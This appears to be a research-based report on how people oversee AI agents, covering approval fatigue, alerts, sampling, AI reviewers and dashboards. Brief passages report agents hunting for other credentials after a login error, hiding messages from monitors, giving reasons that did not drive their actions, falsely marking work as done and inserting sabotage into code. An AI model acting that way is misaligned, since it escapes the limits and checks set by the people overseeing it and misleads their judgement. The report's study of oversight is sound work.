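In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They compared the readings people opened with those needed to verify each diagnosis, and found that people often opened too few. This is a better measure than a count of missed faults, but it still treats every skipped reading as a lapse, even though each reading takes time in a real job.

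The objection also applies to the AI studies. A paid tester loses nothing by approving a dangerous command in a test environment. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked more when the stakes were high and deliberately let trivial work through, which is roughly what Moray and Inagaki would recommend.

Measuring people's confidence is one way to tell whether they are sensibly saving effort or being complacent. Someone who deliberately skips a check knows she is taking a chance, so she should be less sure of the result. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who missed silent errors were nearly as confident as those who caught them. They may have been checking at a reasonable rate, but they didn't seem to know how much risk they were taking.

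### Sending fewer requests

The most obvious remedy for approval fatigue is to request approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two automatic guards, one that sends five actions a day to a person for approval and one that sends five hundred. The second guard can produce the worse outcome, although it looks safer, because its routine requests use up the attention the reviewer needs for the one dangerous request. The argument rests on a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not on observations of real reviewers.

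In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI reviewer handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

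| | Person decides every action | AI reviewer first | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of excessive requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who received fewer requests were no stricter about approving them. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control.

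The experiment doesn't refute the fatigue model. Sessions took about 11 minutes, hardly long enough to tire anyone. Some of the "excessive" actions may also have been welcome, since 88 per cent of the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The third group saw requests only where its members had chosen "ask", and Yan didn't assign all of them at random. Still, an owner who halves her requests can't count on reading the rest twice as carefully. The "never" rules protected the third group best, blocking 31 excessive actions without anyone having to review a request.

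### Approving whole plans

Another way to ask less often is to have the person approve a plan before the agent starts, instead of each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the newer forms of oversight, along with letting people edit a proposed action and having agents flag actions they can't reverse. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to mislead reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

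The best evidence for plan approval is that users in Anthropic's data reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single requests. Plans are easier to judge because they concern what the user wants, which she knows better than the agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it.

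But many users probably rejected plans just because they preferred a different approach, not because they saw a danger. Anthropic has not reported an experiment that plants a dangerous step in a plan to see who spots it. Plans also leave out what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer for other credentials it could use, which no plan would have mentioned. Approving plans can replace many small approvals, but the owner still needs enforced limits on what the agent does afterwards.

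### Planting faults

If people miss faults because faults are rare, a business can make them more common by planting fake ones. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted them.

Laboratory tests of ways to help people find rare targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses, two people searching together and extra targets that were easier to come across. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. It interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did no better than having two people read every image.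 *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find rare ones, though rarity still had a stronger influence than reward.

Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a reminder may not last long with AI agents. When a silent error came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is anywhere near that large, planting a fault once a month would do almost nothing.

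Feedback may work for longer. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent errors they caught rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. By then they had also had more practice and had presumably guessed what the experiment was about, which may explain part of the rise.

Planted faults can also measure how careful the supervisor is. A colleague or a separate program could slip ten wrong refunds into the shop's queue over a month, with a block that stops any of them from being paid, and count how many the shopkeeper refuses. If she catches four, that count is a better guide to how well she checks than her own confidence. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that this method measures only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. A good score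 on wrong refunds therefore doesn't show whether she would catch rude emails.

### Changing the work

In the 1993 flight simulator experiment, people watched an unsteady system far better than a steady one, but making an agent less reliable to keep its supervisor attentive would be impractical. A business can instead hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). People who took over the gauges for ten minutes midway through the experiment were better at catching the automatic system's failures afterwards. The shopkeeper could answer customers herself for one morning a month, which would also help her keep the skill.

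Rest also helps, at least with watching. When Mackworth let people alternate half an hour at the clock with half an hour off, their performance stayed close to its starting level. A company with several supervisors can rotate them so that nobody watches the same display for hours. There seems to be no published test of rotation among people who approve AI agents' requests. It would probably solve only part of the problem there, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's figures.

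An owner who works alone can't rotate with anyone, but she can choose when she approves requests. If they can wait, she could answer twenty at ten in the morning and twenty more after lunch, leaving none for the end of the day. She could also put the requests that move money first. Neither habit would have helped a driver in Tempe much, because the driver had to be ready at every moment, but most decisions in a shop can wait an hour until the owner can concentrate on them.

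## Choosing what to check by alerts, escalation and random samples

Even when rested and free, an owner can review only a small part of what her agents do, so she has to choose which part. Foster lists deciding where to direct attention as the main concern in overseeing agents, whereas the main concern with ordinary software was giving commands.

An action can come to the shopkeeper's attention in three ways. A rule or detector outside the agent can raise an alert, as when a program flags any price below cost. The agent itself can escalate, meaning it stops and hands her the decision. Or software can pick actions at random for her to check, whether or not anything looks wrong.

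Alerts find only what someone wrote a rule for or trained a detector to recognise, so a polite email that promises an impossible delivery date will probably get through. An agent that escalates when it is unsure won't escalate a forged invoice it has mistaken for a real one. Random samples can catch faults that neither the alerts nor the agent flagged, but they usually miss rare ones.

### The arithmetic of alerts

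Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The shopkeeper therefore gets about 209 alerts a day, 9 for harmful actions and 200 for harmless ones. Reading them at 2 minutes each takes her about 7 hours, and one harmful action still goes unflagged.

Only about one alert in 23 is real, although the detector is quite accurate. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. The detector still saves her a lot of work, since reading all 10,000 actions would take 333 hours. Harmful actions are also about 43 times as common among the alerts as among all actions, which should help her because people are bad at finding rare things.

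Many detectors give each action a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The table shows this trade-off for the shop's detector if the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of the same width, placed to match the 2 and 90 per cent above.

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | Alerts a day | Reading time |
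|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 1,009 | 34 hours |
| 2% | 9.0 | 209 | 7 hours |
| 0.5% | 7.8 | 58 | 1.9 hours |
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 16 | 32 minutes |

Each additional harmful action takes the shopkeeper longer to catch as she flags a larger share of harmless ones. Going from flagging 0.1 per cent of harmless actions to 0.5 per cent takes about 47 minutes of extra reading for each additional harmful action caught. Going from 0.5 to 2 per cent takes about 4 hours for each, and going from 2 to 10 per cent takes about 33 hours. Four hours is too long to read to catch a wrong $50 refund, but it is worthwhile if it stops an agent from leaking the customer list.

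The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) notes that designers have had little guidance on this beyond the assumption that people mind both kinds equally. A shopkeeper has no reason to accept that assumption and can set a low threshold for payments and a high one for replies to customers.

### What refineries learned about alarms

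Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few dangerous events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long experienced this.

The usual targets for alarms in such plants come from EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The guide's fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from the standard and an earlier edition of the guide. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, because assessing a problem, acting and seeing the process respond takes about that long. An operator should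 get no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. About 80 per cent of alarms should have low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high.

Real plants were far from these targets when Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared them, using figures from the software company Matrikon:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
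| Most alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If 209 alerts arrive evenly over the shopkeeper's eight-hour day, she gets one every 2.3 minutes, more than four times the recommended rate. The comparison is rough because her alerts take two minutes each, not ten. The IChemE Safety Centre also warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms, and that other industries need to work out their own.

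Aiming only for a target alert rate would be a mistake. Slaugenhaupt, in *From managing to optimizing alarms*, argues that good alarms depend on "making the right choices", not on how many there are. The shopkeeper could get close to the recommended rate by using the threshold in the third row of the threshold table, but her detector would miss more than twice as many harmful actions.

It is better to start by removing alarms that nobody needs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A "Sales are slow today" alert fails this test if the shopkeeper would do nothing about it.

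A few faulty alarms often cause most of the trouble. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of the alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent, but this reduced the average rate by only 26 per cent, from about one a minute. Operators still got roughly seven times as many alarms as the guide recommends.

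Before a plant makes such changes, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests working out what the past month's or year's alarms would have looked like with them in place. A shop owner can easily do the same by running a new rule over last month's actions to see how many alerts it would have raised and whether it would have caught the mistakes she already knows about.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

Average alarm rates are a poor guide to emergencies. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, was followed by fires. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failings. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. The operators' screens gave no proper overview of the process. So many alarms went off during the emergency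 that the operators responded less effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

The alarms were only one failing among several, and more of them would not have helped. Engineers say an alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail when a plant is in trouble, which is when they would be most useful. According to the Energy Institute, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute soon abandon the alarm list and look for the problem some other way.

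A flood of alerts often has a single cause, such as a failure of the shop's payment service that affects all 20 refund agents. The software should combine them into one alert that gives the likely cause and the number of refunds affected, and leave room on the screen for anything unrelated.

### False alarms and trust

When there are too many alarms, people can also learn to ignore them on ordinary days. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute says they had little choice, with 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident.

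Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* tested it on 138 students, who did a demanding task while alarms went off. In each group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were real. "Probability matching" means responding to roughly the share of alarms you expect to be real. If the shopkeeper did this, she would open about 9 of her 209 alerts and, unless she could guess which ones mattered, would most likely find none of the harmful actions.

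False alarms may damage trust more than misses do. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) examined this question. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In experiments the same researchers published the following year, misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. Lower reliance isn't always bad, since a shopkeeper who doubts that silence means safety may check more herself.

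The evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports experiments in which participants ignored driver warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. In one study, false alarms helped, because people who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed something.

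Evidence from real work in hospitals is mostly discouraging. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors were false. The shop's detector, at 96 per cent, is within that range. Intensive care nurses dealt with 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or switched them off when they shouldn't have. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and 4 were mixed.

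People ignore fewer alarms when they can check whether an alarm is real. In one series of laboratory experiments, being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, although the benefit depended on how busy the participants were. An alert about a refund should therefore include the order and the bank's record of the payment, so that the shopkeeper can judge it without opening other programs.

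HSE's *Control systems* gives planning figures for how often operators of well-designed systems fail to respond correctly to an alarm. The typical rate is one time in 10, or at best one in 100 where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. At the typical rate, the shopkeeper would deal correctly with about 8 of her 9 real alerts. She would probably do worse with 200 false ones mixed in.

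### How much a random sample can show

Random checks can find faults that no rule covers, but only if the faults are fairly common. The chance of finding at least one error in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of actions with an error. In the shop, 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, so *p* is 0.1 per cent:

| Random checks | Chance of finding any error | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
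| 100 | 9.5% | 3.3 hours |
| 300 | 26% | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 95% | 100 hours |

A random sample with no errors only shows that the error rate is probably below some limit. Suppose the shopkeeper checks 300 actions and finds nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of all actions had errors, she would find none in the sample only about 5 per cent of the time, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But at 10,000 actions a day, a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 100 errors a day. The usual shortcut for this limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean checks, so she would need 3,000 clean checks to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

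These figures also hold only if she recognises every error she reads. If she misses 30 per cent of them, as people did when looking for rare tools in pictures of luggage, 300 checks that find no errors support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1.4 per cent.

Small samples work much better for finding common faults than rare ones. If 5 per cent of replies to customers are rude, a random sample of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance of including no rude replies. Sampling complements limits and alerts well because reviewers can find faults, such as rudeness, that no one anticipated.

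But the sample has to be random. If the shopkeeper reads the first 20 replies each morning, she may learn mostly about customers who write at night. If the agent chooses the examples, she can't judge the rest from them. She can spread 300 checks over several weeks, but she has to restart the count whenever the agent gets a new model or new instructions, because the earlier checks were of a different system.

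### Checking costly actions more often

Most checks in a purely random sample fall on actions where an error would cost little. Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily actions are large payments, where an error costs $2,000 on average, and the rest are small actions, where an error costs $5. If 0.1 per cent of each kind go wrong, the shop loses about $200 a day on the large payments and $50 on the small actions.

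The shopkeeper has time for 100 checks a day. If she spreads them evenly over all actions, she will usually see one payment and prevent about $2.50 of losses a day. If she checks 80 payments and 20 other actions, she will prevent about $160, assuming she catches every error she reads. She could prevent another $40 by spending all 100 checks on payments, but then she would never find out if the replies became rude. Her figure of 0.1 per cent is only a guess, so she keeps the 20 other checks in case it is wrong.

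She has to check a payment before the money leaves, because by the next day she can only find out what she has lost. A price or a product description can usually wait until the next day. She should therefore give more of her checks to actions she can't reverse, and make those checks in advance.

To estimate the error rate for the whole shop from a weighted sample, she has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all actions. Suppose she finds one error among the 80 payments and two among the 20 other actions. The rates are 1.25 per cent for payments and 10 per cent for the other actions. Because the other actions make up 99 per cent of the total, the estimate for the whole shop is 9.9 per cent, rather than the 3 per cent she would get by dividing three errors by 100 checks. The estimate is very rough because it depends mostly on only 20 checks.

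### When agents ask

Agents can escalate by a rule or on their own judgement. Software can enforce a rule such as "ask before any refund above $200", which then works like an alert. Judgement is more useful when the owner could not have written a rule in advance, such as when a customer's request is ambiguous.

The best recent evidence concerns Claude Code. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's 2026 study of how people use agents, that on complex tasks it stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. The commonest reasons for stopping were these:

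| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these questions were about how to do the work. Only about one in nine were requests for approval before an action, so an owner who counts an agent's questions learns little about how carefully it treats danger. The study also doesn't count the times when an agent should have asked but went ahead, as the Andon Labs agent did when it sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

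In Anthropic's data on agents that other companies build with its models, 87 per cent of actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67 per cent in complex tasks. Complex work therefore depends more on the agent asking a person when it should. Anthropic regards this asking as a safety mechanism that works alongside permissions and human approval. It also advises governments not to require a person to approve every action. Following that advice would suit a company that sells agents, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

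An agent that asks for help whenever it is unsure needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers call an agent well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 95 in 100 of the answers it rates as 95 per cent certain are correct. Reid and colleagues write that language models are prone to inventing answers and "frequently mis-stating confidence". They add that agents do best in software development, where errors surface quickly and programs can check the results. An agent running a shop gets less of this feedback, so the findings on Claude Code may not apply there.

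Poor calibration could leave the shopkeeper unaware of many wrong answers. Suppose the customer agent handles 1,000 messages and has instructions to escalate whenever it is less than 90 per cent sure. It rates 900 answers at 95 per cent and sends them, and passes the other 100 messages to the shopkeeper. If it is well calibrated, about 45 of the 900 answers are wrong. If only 80 per cent of them are right, 180 are wrong, and she hears about none of them. The agent may look reliable in either case because it escalated 100 messages.

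She can check the agent's calibration with a fairly small sample. Among 100 randomly chosen answers in which the agent stated 95 per cent confidence, she should find about 5 errors if it is well calibrated and about 20 if it is right only 80 per cent of the time. If she finds 20, she should stop using its stated confidence to decide what to escalate, and write rules based on the type of action and the amount of money.

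Agents can also escalate too often. An agent that escalates every message makes no mistakes on its own, but its owner has to answer the customers again.

### AI reviewers

Another AI system can do some of this reading. The classifier that blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment was an AI reviewer, and so are the models that read most of the agents' output at Andon Labs. An AI reviewer does not tire, so it can read all 10,000 actions with the same accuracy at any time of day.

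It can also shorten the list of alerts. Suppose a reviewer looks at the shop's 209 alerts, together with the orders and messages behind them, and passes on 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. The shopkeeper then gets 18 alerts, 8 of them real, and reads for 36 minutes instead of 7 hours, but she misses about one more harmful action a day. This works much better than raising the detector's threshold, which would leave her 16 alerts, only 6 of them real.

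This calculation assumes that the reviewer's 90 per cent figure holds for the shop's real alerts. It may not, because the reviewer may miss the same problems as the agents it reviews. Suppose two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about 10 actions will get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, all 100 will, and the second reviewer adds cost without catching anything more. Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's shop, ran on the same model as the agent it managed and was often lenient where that agent was.

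An owner could use a reviewer built on a different company's model, which would probably share fewer of the agent's mistakes. Ordinary software is a safer second check where it can do the job. It can't judge the tone of an apology, but it can compare each payment with the invoice and the delivery note, and a persuasive email won't change the result. An AI reviewer has to read that email, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

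Reid and colleagues also note that agents could evade monitoring by hiding messages to each other in normal-looking text. They caution that some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that later models may not have. A small shop is more likely to have trouble with ordinary mistakes, but both points are reasons to retest a reviewer whenever the models change.

Someone other than the reviewer has to do that testing. Sampling the actions that the reviewer has cleared will rarely turn up a harmful one, because so few remain. Planting known faults, like the wrong refunds used to test the shopkeeper herself, is more informative. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted faults, it probably catches between about 78 and 97 per cent of faults of that kind. The owner can run such a test in an afternoon. She should include some faults taken from real complaints, because a test written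 by the same model that does the reviewing may leave out the cases that the model gets wrong.

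## What a dashboard for oversight has to show

Alerts, questions from agents and the results of random checks may reach the shopkeeper through half a dozen programs, so she needs one screen that brings them together. She will usually only glance at it between other tasks, so it has to show her within a few seconds whether anything is wrong, where, how bad it is, how fast it is growing and what she can do about it.

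Some people who supervise AI agents have no such screen. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes a director there who had seven agents running in seven text windows. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis says people get work done this way but can't see what each agent is doing, how far it has got or how its work relates to the rest.

### Three levels of situation awareness

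The engineer Mica Endsley, who studied fighter pilots, divides situation awareness into perception of the facts, comprehension of what they mean and projection of what comes next. Each level needs something different on the screen:

| Level | What the shopkeeper needs to know | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Refund agent 2 has given 8 refunds in the past hour | The current number, beside the agent's name |
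| Comprehension | That is far more than usual | The normal range, drawn next to the number |
| Projection | The day's refund money will run out soon after noon | The trend, and the time at which it reaches the cap |

The number alone shows her where the refunds are coming from, but she needs the normal range to judge whether anything is wrong and how bad it is. The trend shows how fast the problem is growing. She may know all this and still not know what to do. Endsley treats that decision as a separate matter, so a button that pauses the agent belongs next to the number.

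Endsley and Debra Jones classified errors in pilots' incident reports. About three quarters were failures to perceive the facts, and most of the rest were failures to understand them. An owner should therefore probably make the important numbers easy to see before she adds forecasts.

Forecasts can still matter. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010), 16 people directed simulated robots that collected tokens from a building and had to be out within eight minutes. With eight robots, people tended to send too many inside, then spent the last minute ordering them out empty-handed, and lost more of them. The display did not warn about robots in danger of being left behind until that last minute, and a projection at minute six might have helped.

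Endsley measures situation awareness by stopping a simulation without notice, blanking the screens and asking people what was happening. This shows what they knew, which can differ a lot from how well informed they felt.

### Showing what has to add up

A normal range helps only with faults that push some number outside it. Around 1990, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen wanted displays that would let plant operators recognise faults no designer had foreseen. Their approach, ecological interface design, starts from the relations that hold whenever the process works properly. In a water tank, for example, the change in level must equal the inflow minus the outflow. The display can draw these quantities so that they form a straight line when they agree. A leak makes the line crooked, even if no one anticipated leaks.

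A shop has constraints too. If it had 200 candles, received 100 and sold 80, there should be 220 on the shelf. If someone counts 190, the screen should show the shortfall of 30 next to the numbers used to calculate it. A thief may have taken the candles, or the stock agent may have recorded a delivery that never arrived. Likewise, every refund should belong to an order, and no customer should get back more than they paid.

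Much of the evidence comes from a laboratory simulation of two heated water reservoirs. People generally diagnosed faults better when the display showed such relations than when it showed only the pumps, valves and settings. In a six-month experiment, the benefit depended on whether people actively thought about what they saw. The approach suits money and goods, because their amounts have to add up, but it can't show whether a reply to an angry customer was rude, because a reply has no amounts to check.

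### Muted control-room displays

Many older control-room screens were colourful diagrams of pipes and vessels with numbers scattered over them. Designers of what the industry calls high-performance displays use grey for everything normal and keep bright colours for what needs attention. They also draw each value on a small scale with its normal range marked. Someone who hasn't memorised the usual figure learns little from "Refunds: 8", but can easily see that a mark is far above a shaded band from 0 to 3. About one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, so any change of colour should come with a change of shape.

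The best-known test of these displays used a training simulator at Nova Chemicals. Operators with the newer displays noticed 48 per cent of problems before an alarm sounded, compared with 10 per cent for operators with traditional ones. The group with the newer displays also dealt successfully with 96 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent for the other group, and took about 11 minutes instead of 18. The industry consortium behind the test had also written the design guidelines. The displays differed in layout and navigation as well as colour, so the test can't show how much the grey contributed.

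A muted screen depends on its normal ranges, which can go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* points out that an agent that remembers earlier work changes from week to week, even if nobody modifies it. Recalculating the ranges automatically can hide a gradual change. If refunds rise by 5 per cent a week and the software updates the range every week, each week looks normal, yet refunds double in about 14 weeks. The shopkeeper should keep at least one limit that only she can change.

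How a screen looks can also affect what people think their job is. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), one participant knew the task was to oversee an AI system but fell back into the habit of grading exams because of how the answers were formatted. A shopkeeper who sees a column of replies with a tick box beside each may likewise start proofreading them one by one and miss that forty customers have the same complaint.

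### Explaining what an agent is doing

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory adapted Endsley's levels to the information an agent gives about itself. The lowest level of their transparency model includes the agent's goal and proposed action. The middle level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. If the stock agent proposes to buy 200 candles from a new supplier, the shopkeeper would see the order, then the reason (a lower price), then the expected delivery date with a warning that this supplier is sometimes late.

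Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model on 30 people who directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative, and the first choice was not always the better plan. Every participant worked with all three levels of transparency. At the higher levels, they made better decisions, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. They took no longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor the objective measures showed more workload.

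Other experiments only partly agree. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two in which more transparency helped people perform better and judge when to trust the agent, again without necessarily raising workload. Information about uncertainty did not increase their trust further. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, compared several such studies and found contradictions. In one study, people's trust rose only when they saw the agent's uncertainty, while in another it rose when they saw the agent's reasoning, and uncertainty made no difference. Participants in Mercado's experiment rated the interface highly for usability when it showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, but participants elsewhere found an interface less usable once it included uncertainty.

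These studies give fairly good support for showing reasons, but they don't settle how much to say about uncertainty. Their findings may not carry over well to a shop with 20 agents. Mercado's participants had one agent to read at a time, whereas reading half a minute of reasoning from each of 20 would take 10 minutes, so the shop's dashboard should show these explanations only when the shopkeeper clicks for them. The researchers also built the simulated agents and could make their explanations accurate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which the reasoning that AI agents gave did not reflect what had driven their actions. A false reason might lead the shopkeeper to approve an order that she would have questioned if she had seen no reason.

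### When a clearer screen mainly adds confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, on how to present an agent's work. The agent looked things up and did errands on the web, and left a long record of steps and screenshots. Participants found the record tiring and missed small errors that mattered. In one task, the agent had to compare annual passes with day tickets for an aquarium. In six of the attempts, it could not find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed.

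The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. The list also took longest to use, at almost nine minutes a task against about six and a half for the others. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

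In the last study, participants used a full review screen built around the list, with a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent had met. They took 230 seconds on average to correctly identify a wrong answer, down from 271 with the ordinary screen. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly instead of 35, which is no meaningful improvement. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

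Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to this. The marks followed the agent's own account, so participants saw a green check next to any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the risk is a good reason to use green carefully. On the shopkeeper's screen, green could mean that something other than the agent has confirmed the result, and work that an agent has only reported as finished could stay grey.

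### Studies of people supervising several AI agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment so far in *ParallelPilot*. They first interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once, most often three. The developers stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors were the most urgent of these events, but the developers also missed them most often, so an agent might wait a long time for an answer.

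Long and colleagues then built a dashboard with one card per task. A card is blue while the agent works, turns yellow and blinks when it needs help, and turns green when it reports that it has finished. Each card also has a one-line summary of the work and a button to open the agent's own window. A separate planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other. Sixteen developers spent up to 20 minutes on one project with these tools and up to 20 minutes on another without them:

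| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (out of 7) | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Only the first four differences are statistically significant. Participants got through more work and felt better informed, but they didn't feel much more able to change what the agents did. One participant preferred working without the dashboard, partly because they ended up "not thinking as hard".

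The gain in speed seems reliable for short tasks, though the planning screen may have caused part of it. The gain in awareness is less certain because the developers rated their own awareness, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's study felt more confident without judging better. Because the developers didn't have to review the code, the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more mistakes.

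In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly by asking eight people questions about recordings of agents' work, such as how long a step had taken or which files the agent had produced. With the new interface, they needed 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93 per cent right instead of 80. Some of the difference in accuracy comes from one very poor score with the older interface. The participants also knew what to look for and had guidance on where to find it, whereas a shopkeeper looking at her screen has to work out for herself which question to ask.

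Neither study tested live control of a large group. Zhao and colleagues leave live human steering of several agents to future work, and Long's participants averaged little more than three agents even at their busiest. People may also fail to act on a warning, even with a better display. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when the screen showed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the harmful code.

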